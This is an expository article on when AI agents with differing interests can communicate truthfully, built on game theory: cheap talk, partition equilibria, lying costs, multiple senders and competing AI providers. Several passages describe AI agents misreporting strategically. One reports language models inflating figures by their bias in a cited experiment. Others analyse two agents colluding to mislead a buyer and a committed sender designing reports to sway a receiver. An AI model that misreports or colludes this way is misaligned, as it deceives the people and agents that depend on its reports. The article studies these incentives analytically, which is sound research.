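# When truthful messaging between AI agents with divergent interests can be an equilibrium

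## The reporting problem and the terms it needs

Strategic communication is a part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It covers situations where one party has information and another must act on what the first party reports. Economists have studied it in job applicants, sellers and expert advisers. The same problem now arises between AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that act on someone's behalf. One agent reports to another, which then makes a decision, and their goals differ. The question is when telling the truth is the reporting agent's best choice.

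Suppose a supplier's agent tells a buyer's agent how much stock it has. The buyer's agent must decide how much to order but cannot check the warehouse. AI agents already trade with each other on a small scale. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by the AI company Anthropic with 69 of its employees, Claude models represented both sides of every trade and closed 186 deals over real belongings without human intervention.

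An agent can also hold private knowledge because of how language models work. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that a language model works from a limited window of text, which the agent it reports to may never have seen, and that its intermediate reasoning often stays hidden. This private knowledge matters only when the two agents' aims differ.

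### When the buyer should believe the report

Suppose the warehouse is either full or short, and the buyer's agent can place a large order or a small one. The buyer does better with a large order if the warehouse is full, and with a small order and a second supplier if it is short. Before any message arrives, the buyer's agent thinks the two cases are equally likely. The payoffs below come from *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), where they apply to a job applicant and an employer. In each cell, the supplier's payoff comes first and the buyer's second.

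| | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse full | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Warehouse short, and late delivery hurts the supplier | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Warehouse short, and the supplier profits from a large order anyway | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

The supplier's agent is the *sender*, and the buyer's agent is the *receiver*. The *state* is the condition of the warehouse, which the sender knows and the receiver does not.

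When late delivery hurts the supplier, the buyer should believe the supplier's report. A supplier with a full warehouse earns 2 by saying so and 0 by denying it. A supplier that is short earns 1 by admitting it and 0 by claiming to be full, because the claim would bring in an order it cannot fill. Neither supplier gains by lying, so the buyer does best to act on the report. This pair of strategies is therefore an *equilibrium*, meaning that no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone.

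If the supplier takes payment up front, one payoff in the example might change, so that a large order is worth 2 to the supplier even when it is short. A short supplier then earns 2 by claiming to be full and only 1 by telling the truth, so it claims to be full. The buyer now receives the message "full" whether the warehouse is full or short, so it learns nothing from the message and relies on its prior odds. Under those odds, a large order is worth 0.5 to the buyer on average and a small one 1.5, so it orders small whatever the supplier's agent reports.

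The supplier also loses when the buyer ignores its reports. With truthful reports, the supplier would average 1.5 over the two states and the buyer 2, but with ignored reports they average 0.5 and 1.5. Both would be better off if the supplier could make a *commitment*, that is, bind itself in advance to a rule of honest reporting that it will later wish to break. Without one, the supplier's temptation to misreport in one state makes its reports uninformative in both. *Buying from the Babbling Retailer?* (Allon and Bassamboo, 2011) reaches much the same result in a model of a retailer that announces whether goods are available. A single retailer whose customers are all alike cannot make its unverifiable announcements informative. When customers differ, the paper finds conditions under which the retailer can influence them, though effective demand does not change.

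Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a graduate course at MIT, states the general test. Write θ for the state, a_R(θ) for the action the receiver would take if it knew the state, and u_S for the sender's payoff. If the receiver has a single best action in each state, an equilibrium that reveals everything exists exactly when

u_S(a_R(θ), θ) ≥ u_S(a_R(θ′), θ) for every pair of states θ and θ′.

In words, the receiver's response to the truth must, in every state, give the sender at least as high a payoff as the response to any other claim. A single exception breaks the equilibrium. In the table, the short supplier is an exception because it gets 1 from the truth and 2 from the lie.

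A model with only two states cannot represent a sender that wants *slightly* more than the truth would bring. To allow for this, let the state θ be the number of units the supplier has in stock and the action a be the number the buyer orders. The buyer, who is the receiver, wants the order to equal the stock. The supplier, who is the sender, can restock and deliver late, so it wants the order to be b units higher. This b is the *bias*, the distance between the actions the sender and receiver want in the same state. The usual payoffs are −(a − θ)² for the receiver and −(a − θ − b)² for the sender, so each loses the square of the distance between the actual order and the order it wants.

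A sender with a small bias may still report truthfully. Wolitzky works through a case with four evenly spaced states, which in units of stock could be 0, 40, 80 and 120, and a bias of 30. A supplier with nothing in stock then wants an order of 30. An honest report brings an order of 0, which is 30 too low, while claiming 40 brings an order of 40, which is only 10 too high, so the supplier's agent lies. With a bias of 10, the honest report would miss by 10 and the lie by 30, so the agent would tell the truth. The agent gains from lying only if the bias exceeds half the gap between neighboring states, which is 20 here. As the gaps shrink, any given bias eventually breaks the truthful equilibrium, because the sender can exaggerate only slightly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that when the state varies continuously, the sender in effect reveals only which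 interval the state lies in.

### Why silence is always possible

The supplier's message in these examples is *cheap talk*, meaning that it costs nothing to send, commits nobody to anything, and can't be checked by the buyer. Every cheap-talk game has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which messages have no effect. If the buyer's agent ignores all messages, no message changes the order, so the supplier's agent loses nothing by sending noise. If the messages are noise, the buyer's agent is right to ignore them. Each strategy is therefore a best response to the other, whatever the payoffs are, even when the two agents want exactly the same thing.

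The agents' payoffs therefore aren't enough to prove that they *will* communicate, but they do determine whether a truthful equilibrium exists alongside the babbling one. When the agents have identical interests, a truthful equilibrium exists. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium gives both sides the same payoffs as babbling.

Farrell and Rabin consider the babbling equilibrium absurd when the players share a language and the speaker does better by being honest. People start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Two agents built on language models presumably start from the usual meanings too, because they learned them from much the same text, but the proof does not rely on this.

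A truthful equilibrium can also be implausible. Farrell and Rabin describe a worker who knows which of two jobs is worth doing. She earns 2 if she reveals it before the employer hires her, and 3 if the employer hires her as a manager without knowing which job it is. In one equilibrium she reveals it, but this requires the employer to interpret anything she might say, even a flat refusal to answer, as naming one of the two jobs. In practice she would refuse, and the employer would understand that she was refusing.

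### Literal truth and informativeness

*Literal truth* means that what a message states is correct, and *informativeness* is how much the receiver can infer from the message. A supplier's agent that adds 10 units to every count always sends a false message, but a buyer's agent that knows this can subtract 10 to get the exact figure. An agent that has 500 units in stock and reports "at least five" is telling the truth, but it tells the buyer almost nothing useful.

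The proofs are about whether messages are informative, not whether they are literally true. In Farrell and Rabin's first example, the applicant could also say "swordfish" when her ability is high and "sauerkraut" when it is low, or swap the words "high" and "low", and this would still be an equilibrium provided the employer understands the code. Wolitzky therefore defines a *fully revealing* equilibrium as one in which no two states ever produce the same message, whatever the words mean. Theorists can always relabel the messages of such an equilibrium so that each names the true state, which is why they switch freely between "revealing" and "truthful". Someone checking an agent's logs for lies cannot treat the two as equivalent, because a message can reveal the state and still be literally false.

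When the two agents' interests coincide, adding 10 does no harm if the buyer's agent knows the habit. But suppose the supplier's agent adds 10 because it wants the order to come out 10 units high. Once the buyer's agent subtracts 10, the supplier's agent has a reason to add 20, and once the buyer's agent subtracts 20, it has a reason to add 30. No habit of reporting exact figures is stable here, because the inflated report reveals the true figure only while the supplier's agent keeps to its habit, and it would gain by dropping it.

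Language models seem to do this. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, showed eight models a number between 0 and 1, told them the payoff rule with its bias, and asked for a message to a receiver. The models mostly announced the number plus the bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of their figures fell within 0.002 of that sum. This would be optimal against a receiver who took every figure at face value. But the receiver in the study was a statistical procedure fitted to the senders' messages, so it undid the constant shift and landed near the true number, and the models gained nothing by exaggerating. Nearly all of these messages would fail a test of literal truth, yet on a measure of information that runs from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation, the seven models that reliably followed the format averaged between 0.82 and 0.96 at the various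 positive biases.

### What an AI agent's interests can be

All of this assumes that the agents, which are programs, have payoffs. The most obvious candidate is what the user asked for. In Project Deal, employees told Claude what they wanted to sell, at what price and in what manner, and their answers went into the instructions of the agent that represented them. But an instruction is not the same as a payoff. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not get significantly higher prices once Anthropic allowed for their higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. In *When Agents Meet*, a study from the software company Salesforce (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), buyer and seller agents negotiated ten terms of a car purchase. Sellers who learned the buyer's priorities got worse results, and the share of failed deals rose from 13 to 22 percent, so the sellers' choices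 were apparently not maximizing the dealer's margin.

Another candidate is the reward used to train the agent. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, take this reading seriously but note that it reveals little about a finished model. Developers first reward a model for predicting the next piece of text, then modify the result with further rewards in complicated ways, and the resulting preference is often opaque. It also depends on the model's current instructions.

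The least demanding reading is that "interests" are shorthand for a stable pattern in an agent's choices. Economists apply this reading to people and call it revealed preference. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) extends the idea to AI systems using a family of theorems, which show that behavior satisfies certain consistency axioms if and only if some well-defined objective would produce it. If an agent picks a large order over a small one, a small one over none, and none over a large one, no payoff fits its choices. The choices of an agent without such cycles may fit a payoff, and the proofs require only that they do. The agent doesn't have to want anything in the way a person does, and the payoff can come from a user, a training run or an accident.

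Agents can fail to meet even this modest requirement. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) estimated language models' preferences from their choices in simple games about dividing money, and found that most models favored equal splits, more strongly than human subjects in similar experiments. These preferences shifted when the researchers reworded the task to hide its social context. If a supplier's agent has one bias under one prompt and another under the next, each proof still applies for each prompt separately. The receiver is in a worse position, because the standard model assumes that both sides know the bias b, and the receiver may not know which prompt the agent was given.

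### Unchecked messages, proofs and designed consequences

How much a receiver can learn depends on which messages the sender can send, as well as on the bias. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of the theory of direct communication into two classes. One is cheap talk. In the other, which Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. For example, the supplier's agent might attach a signed reading from a meter in the warehouse. Any supplier can leave the reading out, but a short supplier cannot produce one that shows a full warehouse. Such a reading is called a *verifiable message*. The formal difference is small. In cheap talk every message is available in every state, whereas a piece of evidence is available only in the states that can produce it.

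Another remedy is to change the consequences of a message while leaving it unverifiable. The operator of a marketplace could fine any supplier that reports a full warehouse and then fails to deliver. In the version of the table where the short supplier is tempted, lying gains it 1, so any certain fine above 1 makes honesty the better choice. Rules like this, fixed in advance to turn reports into decisions and rewards, are called a *mechanism*. The operator must be able to see the failed delivery and must be bound to collect the fine. In cheap talk, Wolitzky notes, the receiver cannot commit to a rule for responding to messages, nor the sender to a rule for sending them. Real systems can mix these settings, and Bergemann and colleagues combine designed rewards with certificates that an agent can hide but not forge.

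A proof shows what follows for any agents whose choices fit the assumed payoffs, and a simulation shows where agents that learn by one particular rule end up. An experiment shows what particular senders and receivers did under particular instructions, which may not match either. *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* gives an example from a supply chain. A manufacturer buying from a supplier has a private demand forecast and an incentive to inflate it so that the supplier will build ample capacity. The only equilibrium is uninformative, but people who played the game in the laboratory cooperated even without reputations to protect or complex contracts to bind them.

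## How much truth unverifiable messages can carry

When the supplier's agent wants an order only slightly larger than the truth would bring, its messages can still carry some information, and Crawford and Sobel worked out how much. Most applied work uses the simplest version of their model, which has the same bias b and squared losses as the earlier stock example. The stock θ is now a fraction of a full warehouse, from 0 to 1, and both agents know that every level is equally likely.

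### Why exact figures fail

Suppose the buyer believed every exact figure and ordered that amount. An honest supplier would get an order b below the one it wants. Claiming θ + b would get it exactly that order, and any exaggeration smaller than 2b would bring the order closer. Because the stock can take any value, the supplier can always exaggerate slightly unless the warehouse is full, however small b is. Exact truth is therefore never an equilibrium when b is above 0.

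Vaguer messages can remain truthful in equilibrium because the supplier can no longer exaggerate slightly. They must be vague enough that any two neighboring orders an equilibrium produces are at least 2b apart. At some stock level t, the supplier is indifferent between the two orders, so its ideal order, t + b, lies halfway between them. Only suppliers with stock at or below t choose the lower order. The buyer knows this and sets the lower order at the average of those stock levels, which is at most t and therefore at least b below t + b. The upper order must be equally far above t + b.

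Only a finite number of orders with that spacing fit between 0 and 1, so the supplier can tell the buyer only which of a few intervals the stock lies in. Economists call this a *partition equilibrium*.

### Where the intervals fall

The interval boundaries are t₀, t₁, …, t_N, with t₀ = 0 and t_N = 1. A buyer who learns only that the stock lies between two boundaries orders the midpoint, which is the average stock in that interval and so minimizes the expected squared loss.

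Now consider a supplier whose stock sits exactly on the boundary t_j. It must be indifferent between the orders on either side. If it strictly preferred the upper one, a supplier just below the boundary would prefer it too and would claim the wrong interval. Its ideal order must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

t_j + b = ½ [(t_{j−1} + t_j)/2 + (t_j + t_{j+1})/2].

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

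t_{j+1} − t_j = (t_j − t_{j−1}) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, so reports of low stock are more precise than reports of high stock, as one might expect from a sender known to exaggerate.

If the first interval has length ℓ, the lengths of N intervals add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), and this total must equal 1. The first interval has a positive length only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1.

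Two intervals require b below 1/4, three require b below 1/12, and four require b below 1/24. If b is 1/4 or more, only the babbling equilibrium exists. For smaller b, the largest possible number of intervals is −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues calculated the exact partitions for four biases as a baseline for their language models. The last row below adds the limiting case.

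| Bias b | Most intervals | Boundaries inside the range | Buyer's loss | Supplier's loss | Supplier's loss if the buyer could trust exact figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 | 0.0144 |
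| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.0833 | 0.1458 | 0.0625 |

Even a tiny bias causes a disproportionate loss. In the first row, the supplier wants only one hundredth of a warehouse more than the buyer does. That disagreement alone would lower the supplier's payoff by 0.0001, but the vagueness it causes lowers each side's payoff by about 33 times as much.

### What enforced truth is worth

With a bias of 0.12, the second interval must be 0.48 longer than the first, and the two must add up to 1, so the intervals are [0, 0.26] and [0.26, 1]. The supplier's agent in effect reports "low" or "high", and the buyer orders 0.13 or 0.63. A supplier with a stock of exactly 0.26 wants an order of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both of those orders.

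Within an interval of length ℓ, the buyer's expected squared error is ℓ²/12, and the stock falls in that interval with probability ℓ. The buyer's overall loss is therefore

(0.26³ + 0.74³)/12 = 0.0352.

Under babbling, the buyer always orders 0.5 and loses 1/12. A one-word message from a biased supplier therefore cuts the buyer's loss by 58 percent.

The supplier's loss exceeds the buyer's by exactly b². Within each interval, the buyer's order is right for the buyer on average, so the supplier's loss is the buyer's loss plus the loss from an average order 0.12 below what the supplier wants, or 0.0352 + 0.0144 = 0.0496. If something forced the supplier to report the exact stock, and the buyer knew this, the buyer would lose 0 and the supplier 0.0144, each 0.0352 less than before.

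Before the supplier's agent checks the warehouse, both sides prefer enforced truth to cheap talk, and each would pay at most 0.0352 for it. If they can share the cost, a scheme that costs more than 0.0704 in total isn't worth having.

Once the supplier's agent has seen its stock, it may no longer prefer enforced truth. A supplier with a stock of 0.51 wants an order of 0.63, and the vague message "high" produces exactly that order. Suppliers with a stock below 0.13 or between 0.39 and 0.63, who make up 37 percent of cases, do better with a vague message than with enforced truth. An agreement to enforce the truth therefore has to bind the supplier before it learns its stock.

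Instead of relying on enforced truth, the buyer could let the supplier's agent set the order. The agent would always choose θ + 0.12, which gives the buyer a loss of 0.0144 and the supplier no loss, so both prefer this to the vague message. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* recounts Dessein's 2002 result that, in this model, delegation is better for the receiver than cheap talk whenever cheap talk can convey any information. If delegation is possible, the buyer would pay at most 0.0144 for enforced truth, and the supplier would pay nothing. But delegation needs a commitment too, because a buyer who sees an order for 0.62 can work out that the stock is 0.50 and will then want to cut the order.

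### Stock that comes in steps

Exact truth failed because a slightly higher state was always there to claim. If stock comes only in full pallets, so that the possible levels are a distance d apart, the half-gap rule from Wolitzky's four-state example applies. Exact truth is an equilibrium whenever

b ≤ d/2.

Even the smallest upward lie then overshoots the supplier's ideal order by at least as much as the truth falls short of it.

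*Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) gives a case with three equally likely states, 0, ½ and 1, and a bias below ¼. In one equilibrium, the sender reveals every state. In another, the sender reveals state 0 but sends the same message for ½ and 1, to which the receiver responds with ¾. In a third, called babbling, the messages carry no information. At a bias of 0.12, the receiver could lose nothing with these three states, but loses at least 0.0352 with a continuous state. Whether the state is discrete or continuous can matter as much as the size of the bias.

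Rounding the *messages* does not have the same effect. Suppose the stock can take any value, the bias is 0.12, and a marketplace allows only two reports, "lower half" and "upper half". If the buyer takes these literally, it orders 0.25 or 0.75. Every supplier with a stock above 0.38 then claims the upper half, because its ideal order is closer to 0.75. Once the buyer notices, it lowers its two orders to 0.19 and 0.69, and the point at which suppliers switch drops to 0.32. It falls to 0.29 and then 0.275 in the next two rounds, and continues toward 0.26, the boundary in the partition equilibrium, where "upper half" means about the upper three quarters.

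### When lying has a price

So far a false message has cost the sender nothing. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, add a cost that grows with the size of the lie. It might stand for the risk of a fine, the work of making false records consistent, or a reluctance to lie. The sender reports a figure m and loses

(a − θ − b)² + k(m − θ)²,

where k sets the price of lying. Unlike in cheap talk, literal truth now matters in its own right, because the cost depends on what the figure claims.

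Let the state range over the whole number line for the moment, and guess that the sender always adds the same amount c to the truth. The receiver knows this and subtracts c, so a report of m leads to the action m − c. The sender then chooses m to minimize

(m − c − θ − b)² + k(m − θ)².

At the minimum, the derivative is zero:

(m − c − θ − b) + k(m − θ) = 0.

If the guess is right, m equals θ + c, and the equation reduces to −b + kc = 0. This gives

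c = b/k.

The sender's loss is U-shaped in m, so no other report does better. Every report in this equilibrium misstates the state by b/k but still reveals it exactly, so the receiver's prior odds don't matter.

A penalty for lying gives the supplier that wanted 10 units too many a point at which to stop exaggerating, which it lacked before. Each further unit of exaggeration adds more to the penalty than the last, and at b/k units the added penalty equals the gain from a higher order. With a bias of b = 10 units and k = ½, the supplier exaggerates by 20 units.

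The sender incurs a penalty for these lies even though they fool nobody. It keeps lying because the receiver would still subtract b/k from an honest report and act on a figure that is too low. The penalty is k(b/k)², or b²/k, so a smaller k leads to a larger total penalty. At a bias of 0.12, the penalty is 0.0144 if k is 1 and 0.0576 if k is ¼.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested language models under a payoff rule that did not penalize lying. The models still added b to the true figure, as a sender with k = 1 would.

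#### Limits on what the sender can claim

Real quantities usually have limits. In general, a sender that reveals its state must gain nothing by passing for a slightly higher one. If m(θ) is its report in state θ and m′(θ) is how fast the report rises with the state, this requires

k · (m(θ) − θ) · m′(θ) = b.

The left side is the extra cost of lying and the right side is the gain from a higher action, after dividing both by 2. A constant inflation of b/k satisfies the equation, since m′ is then 1.

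A lower limit on the state changes little. When the state runs from 0 upward, Kartik and colleagues find a fully revealing equilibrium in which the sender at 0 tells the literal truth, because the receiver cannot mistake 0 for a lower state. The sender's inflation grows with the state and approaches b/k.

An upper limit on reports does more harm. A supplier can't claim more than a full warehouse, or 1. Because suppliers must report more than they have, their reports reach 1 before their stock does, and suppliers with still more stock have no higher figure to claim. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* shows that full revelation is then impossible however large the penalty for lying, provided the truthful report always carries the smallest penalty. In the equilibria it studies, suppliers with stock below some cutoff reveal it through inflated figures, and all those above the cutoff claim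 the maximum.

The loss of information can still be small. With a bias of 0.12 and k = 1, the paper's formulas give a cutoff of about 0.83. The buyer's expected loss falls from 0.0352 under cheap talk to about 0.0004, and the supplier's falls from 0.0496 to about 0.027, including the cost of its lies. A supplier would therefore choose, before it knows its stock, to make its own lying costly.

A penalty for lying also lets messages carry information at larger biases. In these equilibria, communication fails completely only when b is at least k + ¼, compared with ¼ when there is no penalty. As k rises, reports approach the literal truth. As k falls toward zero, nearly every supplier claims a full warehouse, and any remaining information must come from unpenalized remarks accompanying the figure, such as expressions of confidence. In the paper's numerical results, once k is at least ¼, the receiver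 does better by listening than by delegating, whatever the bias.

#### Receivers who believe what they read

Credulous receivers can have much the same effect as a penalty for lying. Suppose a supplier's agent announces its stock to many buyers' agents, a share λ of which take the figure literally, and the supplier cares about the average order. Kartik and colleagues find that if there is no upper limit on the figures, the supplier's agent inflates every report by b/λ.

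The buyers who understand this work out the exact stock. The credulous ones order b/λ too much, which raises the average order to θ + b, exactly what the supplier wants. If the bias is 0.12 and half the buyers are credulous, each of them orders 0.24 too much. If only a tenth are credulous, each of them orders 1.2 too much. The average order is what the supplier wants in both cases, so it has no reason to reduce its bias. Kartik and colleagues see this as an argument for rules that protect credulous receivers, such as the mandatory separation of a bank's research from its investment business.

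### Which equilibrium to expect

An equilibrium exists for every number of intervals up to the maximum. At a bias of 0.12, the two agents could settle on "low" and "high", or they could babble, and the equations don't determine which.

Economists usually pick the equilibrium with the most intervals because both sides do better in it on average before anyone knows the state. Chen and colleagues find this argument weak, since a sender that already knows the state may prefer a different equilibrium. For example, a supplier with a stock of 0.38 wants an order of 0.50. A buyer who ignores all messages will order that amount, but in the two-interval equilibrium the buyer will order 0.63.

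Under one proposed test, an equilibrium fails if the sender in the lowest state would rather prove its state than accept what the equilibrium gives it. Suppose a supplier with an empty warehouse wants an order of 0.12. Proving that the warehouse is empty would bring an order of 0, which is 0.12 too low. Babbling brings an order of 0.50, which is 0.38 too high, so babbling fails the test. The equilibrium with two intervals brings an order of 0.13, which is only 0.01 too high, so it passes. In the uniform-quadratic case, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes.

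The test depends on what a sender would prove, which may seem odd in a game without proof, but it has two defenses. One is that the sender is tempted to exaggerate, so letting it prove that its stock is *no higher* than it says seems harmless. The other comes from Chen and colleagues, who add a small penalty for lying and let it shrink to zero. The equilibria can then converge only to ones that pass the test, as long as suppliers with more stock never report lower figures and buyers never answer a higher figure with a smaller order. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik 2004) had reached a similar result for senders that combine cheap talk with a report that carries a penalty for lying. Under a restriction on how the receiver interprets unexpected reports, any positive penalty eliminates babbling, unless babbling was already the only cheap-talk equilibrium.

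This seems a better reason to expect informative messages than the appeal to average payoffs, because a sender can rarely falsify a real report without any downside. But it assumes that the agents are already at an equilibrium. In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) address how agents might reach one. They require both players to use monotonic strategies, which roughly means that the sender uses higher messages in higher states and the receiver takes higher actions after higher messages. Under a standard regularity condition, players who keep adjusting to each other then converge to a single outcome, much as the switching point moved toward 0.26 in the marketplace with two reports. Reinforcement learners trained on these payoffs have also reached the equilibrium that is best for both sides on average.

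### How far the result extends

Crawford and Sobel proved that the interval structure holds beyond the case of a uniform state and squared losses, for any smooth distribution that covers the whole range and a broad class of payoffs. Each side must have a single best action in every state, both must want higher actions in higher states, and the sender's ideal action must be always above the receiver's or always below it. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) used a counterexample to show that some statements in the proof that such equilibria exist were incorrect. They also gave a corrected proof, so the theorem stands. The errors do not affect the figures for the uniform-quadratic case, because the boundary equation constructs each equilibrium directly.

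Those figures apply only to that case. If some stock levels are more likely than others, the buyer's best order is no longer the midpoint, and the intervals no longer grow by 4b. With other loss functions, vagueness may hurt one side more than the other, and that side would then gain more from enforced truth. Crawford and Sobel also needed an extra condition to show that each number of intervals has only one equilibrium and that both sides gain on average from more intervals. The uniform-quadratic case meets that condition.

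When states and actions have no natural order, there may be no simple formula. In *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) study games with a finite table of payoffs, like the one for the full and short warehouse. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether the receiver can do better than under babbling, so no known method stays fast on every such game as the table grows. The problem is easy when the number of states is fixed or when the receiver has only two actions, such as a large order and a small one.

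A supplier that takes payment up front is an example of the least promising kind of sender. Chen and colleagues note that when every increase in the order makes the sender better off, the only equilibrium outcome of cheap talk is uninformative.

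## Adding senders, repetition or a mediator

A buyer that cannot check a supplier's messages may be able to ask a second agent, trade with the same supplier again, or have a third party relay the messages. Any of these can make cheap talk more truthful without requiring evidence or payments for reports.

### Two senders and one number

Suppose a warehouse's agent and a trucking company's agent both know the stock, and both want the order to be b higher than the buyer does. The buyer asks them separately and orders the lower of the two figures. If one agent tells the truth, the other cannot raise the order by exaggerating and would not gain by lowering it, so it has no incentive to lie. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, prove that full revelation is an equilibrium whenever two senders' biases point in the same direction, however large they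 are.

Agents seem unlikely to play this equilibrium. Under the buyer's rule, an agent that reports the order it wants, θ + b, never does worse than one that reports θ, and it does better whenever the other agent exaggerates too. If both report θ + b, both get the order they want without having to agree on anything beforehand.

Truthful reporting is even harder to sustain if the second agent sees the first one's report. The first can then exaggerate slightly, and the second gains more by repeating the figure than by correcting it. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, studied a decision maker who consults two experts in turn and found that no equilibrium reveals everything the experts know. Consulting both never helps if their biases point the same way but always helps if their biases are opposed, in which case a chance for rebuttal can bring out the full truth.

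Opposed senders that report separately can also reveal everything if their biases are small enough. If the stock lies between 0 and 1, one sender wants the order b₁ too high, and the other wants it b₂ too low, Ambrus and Takahashi's general condition reduces to b₁ + b₂ ≤ ½. Two opposed senders with biases of 0.12 each meet this condition, since their biases sum to 0.24, but either one alone would leave the buyer with a loss of 0.0352.

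The difficulty arises when the reports disagree. Suppose the upward-biased agent reports 0.6 and the other reports 0.5. If the stock is really 0.5, the first agent has lied and wants an order of 0.62. To leave it no better off than telling the truth, the buyer must order at most 0.50 or at least 0.74. If the stock is really 0.6, the second agent has lied and wants an order of 0.48, so the buyer must order at most 0.36 or at least 0.60. To deter both lies, the buyer must therefore order at most 0.36 or at least 0.74, and must believe the stock level justifies that order, even though neither agent reported a figure near either amount.

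### Two senders and several quantities

A buyer of both chairs and tables may get truthful answers more easily. Suppose one agent wants b more chairs than the buyer does but agrees about tables, and another wants b more tables but agrees about chairs. The buyer asks the first agent only about tables and the second only about chairs. Neither can use its answer to get the extra units it wants, so both tell the truth.

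Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that full revelation is possible for almost any pair of biases in such problems, even when the conflict of interest is arbitrarily large. Think of each bias as an arrow in the space of possible orders. The buyer lets each sender's report move the order only at right angles to that sender's arrow. If a false report moves the order by a distance s, then by Pythagoras's theorem the sender's loss is

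b² + s²,

which is smallest when s is 0. Unless the two arrows lie along the same line, the two reports together determine the whole order.

This works neatly only if every combination of reports could be true. Ambrus and Takahashi give the example of a policymaker who divides a fixed budget among education, the military and healthcare. One adviser favors education and the other favors the military, so the policymaker asks each about the other's favorite. But an adviser can name a sum that, added to the other's figure, exceeds the budget. When the advisers' biases are large, the policymaker may have no response to such reports that deters both advisers from lying. When the set of possible states is bounded and has a smooth edge, full revelation can be an equilibrium under arbitrarily large biases only if the biases point in exactly the same direction.

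Ambrus and Takahashi also consider requiring nearly matching reports to lead to nearly the same action as matching ones, which would rule out the strange orders of 0.36 and 0.74. Under this requirement, if the set of possible states is two-dimensional and has a smooth edge, full revelation fails whenever the biases differ in direction, even if they are small. The senders can still convey some information under mild conditions, unless their biases are exactly opposed.

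Other results are more favorable to Battaglini's idea. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, assume the receiver is unsure of both the direction and the size of each sender's bias. They find that if a fully revealing equilibrium exists under those conditions, there is also one in which small deviations bring only small punishments. Senders may also observe the state with errors, so that honest reports disagree. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Robust Almost Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multi-Sender Cheap Talk*, show that if the range of states is large enough, the most informative equilibria approach full revelation as the errors shrink.

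None of this protects the buyer from collusion. Under honest reporting, the chair-loving agent and the table-loving agent each lose b². If each adds b/2 to the item it reports on, as a favor to the other, both items end up b/2 away from what each agent wants, and each agent loses only b²/2. If the buyer suspects nothing, its loss rises from 0 to b²/2. In a single round, each agent does better by accepting the favor without returning it, so the deal needs enforcement.

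### Competing AI providers

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, consider a user who can consult several AI models, each with its own bias. The user's payoff from action a in state θ is u(a, θ), and provider i's is U_i(a, θ), all on a scale from 0 to 1. Their condition is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs comes close to the user's. There must be weights w_i that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

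|w₁U₁(a, θ) + … + w_kU_k(a, θ) + c − u(a, θ)| ≤ ε for every a and θ.

In their example, each medical model wants good treatment for the patient but favors one company's drugs. If all the drug companies take part, the favoritism cancels in the average, even though no single model is well aligned. In the stock example, biases of 0.1 and −0.3 cancel with weights of ¾ and ¼. Two upward biases never cancel, and neither do the biases of the chair and table agents, so Battaglini's method covers cases that this condition excludes.

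In every equilibrium, the user gets at least what a perfectly aligned model would provide, minus 2ε. The proof is short for the version in which the user tries out the providers and then picks the best one. Suppose the user got less than this bound. Any provider could then switch to behaving like a perfectly aligned model, and the user would pick it. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs would not rise either. But this average tracks the user's payoff to within ε, so the user could gain at most 2ε from the switch, which contradicts the assumption.

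#### What commitment contributes

Collina and colleagues assume that each provider commits, before the user arrives, to a rule for how its model will respond in any conversation. They argue that this fits current models, whose weights are fixed before release. Without the commitment, babbling would again be an equilibrium, and a guarantee covering every equilibrium would fail.

In the standard example, a sender that could commit to any reporting rule would choose to tell the truth, even without competing senders. As Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) point out in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, the sender's expected loss can't fall below b², and truthful reporting achieves that minimum.

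Other senders would use the same power to mislead. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a single committed sender that wants the receiver to answer "yes" to as many questions as possible, whatever the facts. Suppose the warehouse is full 30 percent of the time and the supplier's agent always wants a large order. The agent's best rule is to report "full" whenever the warehouse is full and in three sevenths of the cases when it isn't. A report of "full" is then right half the time, just enough for the buyer to follow it. The buyer places the right order 70 percent of the time, the same as if it ignored the agent and always ordered small. Yachbes and Tardos prove that a receiver facing several such questions gains nothing from the messages if the answers are independent, and otherwise gets at most 1.5 times what it would get without them.

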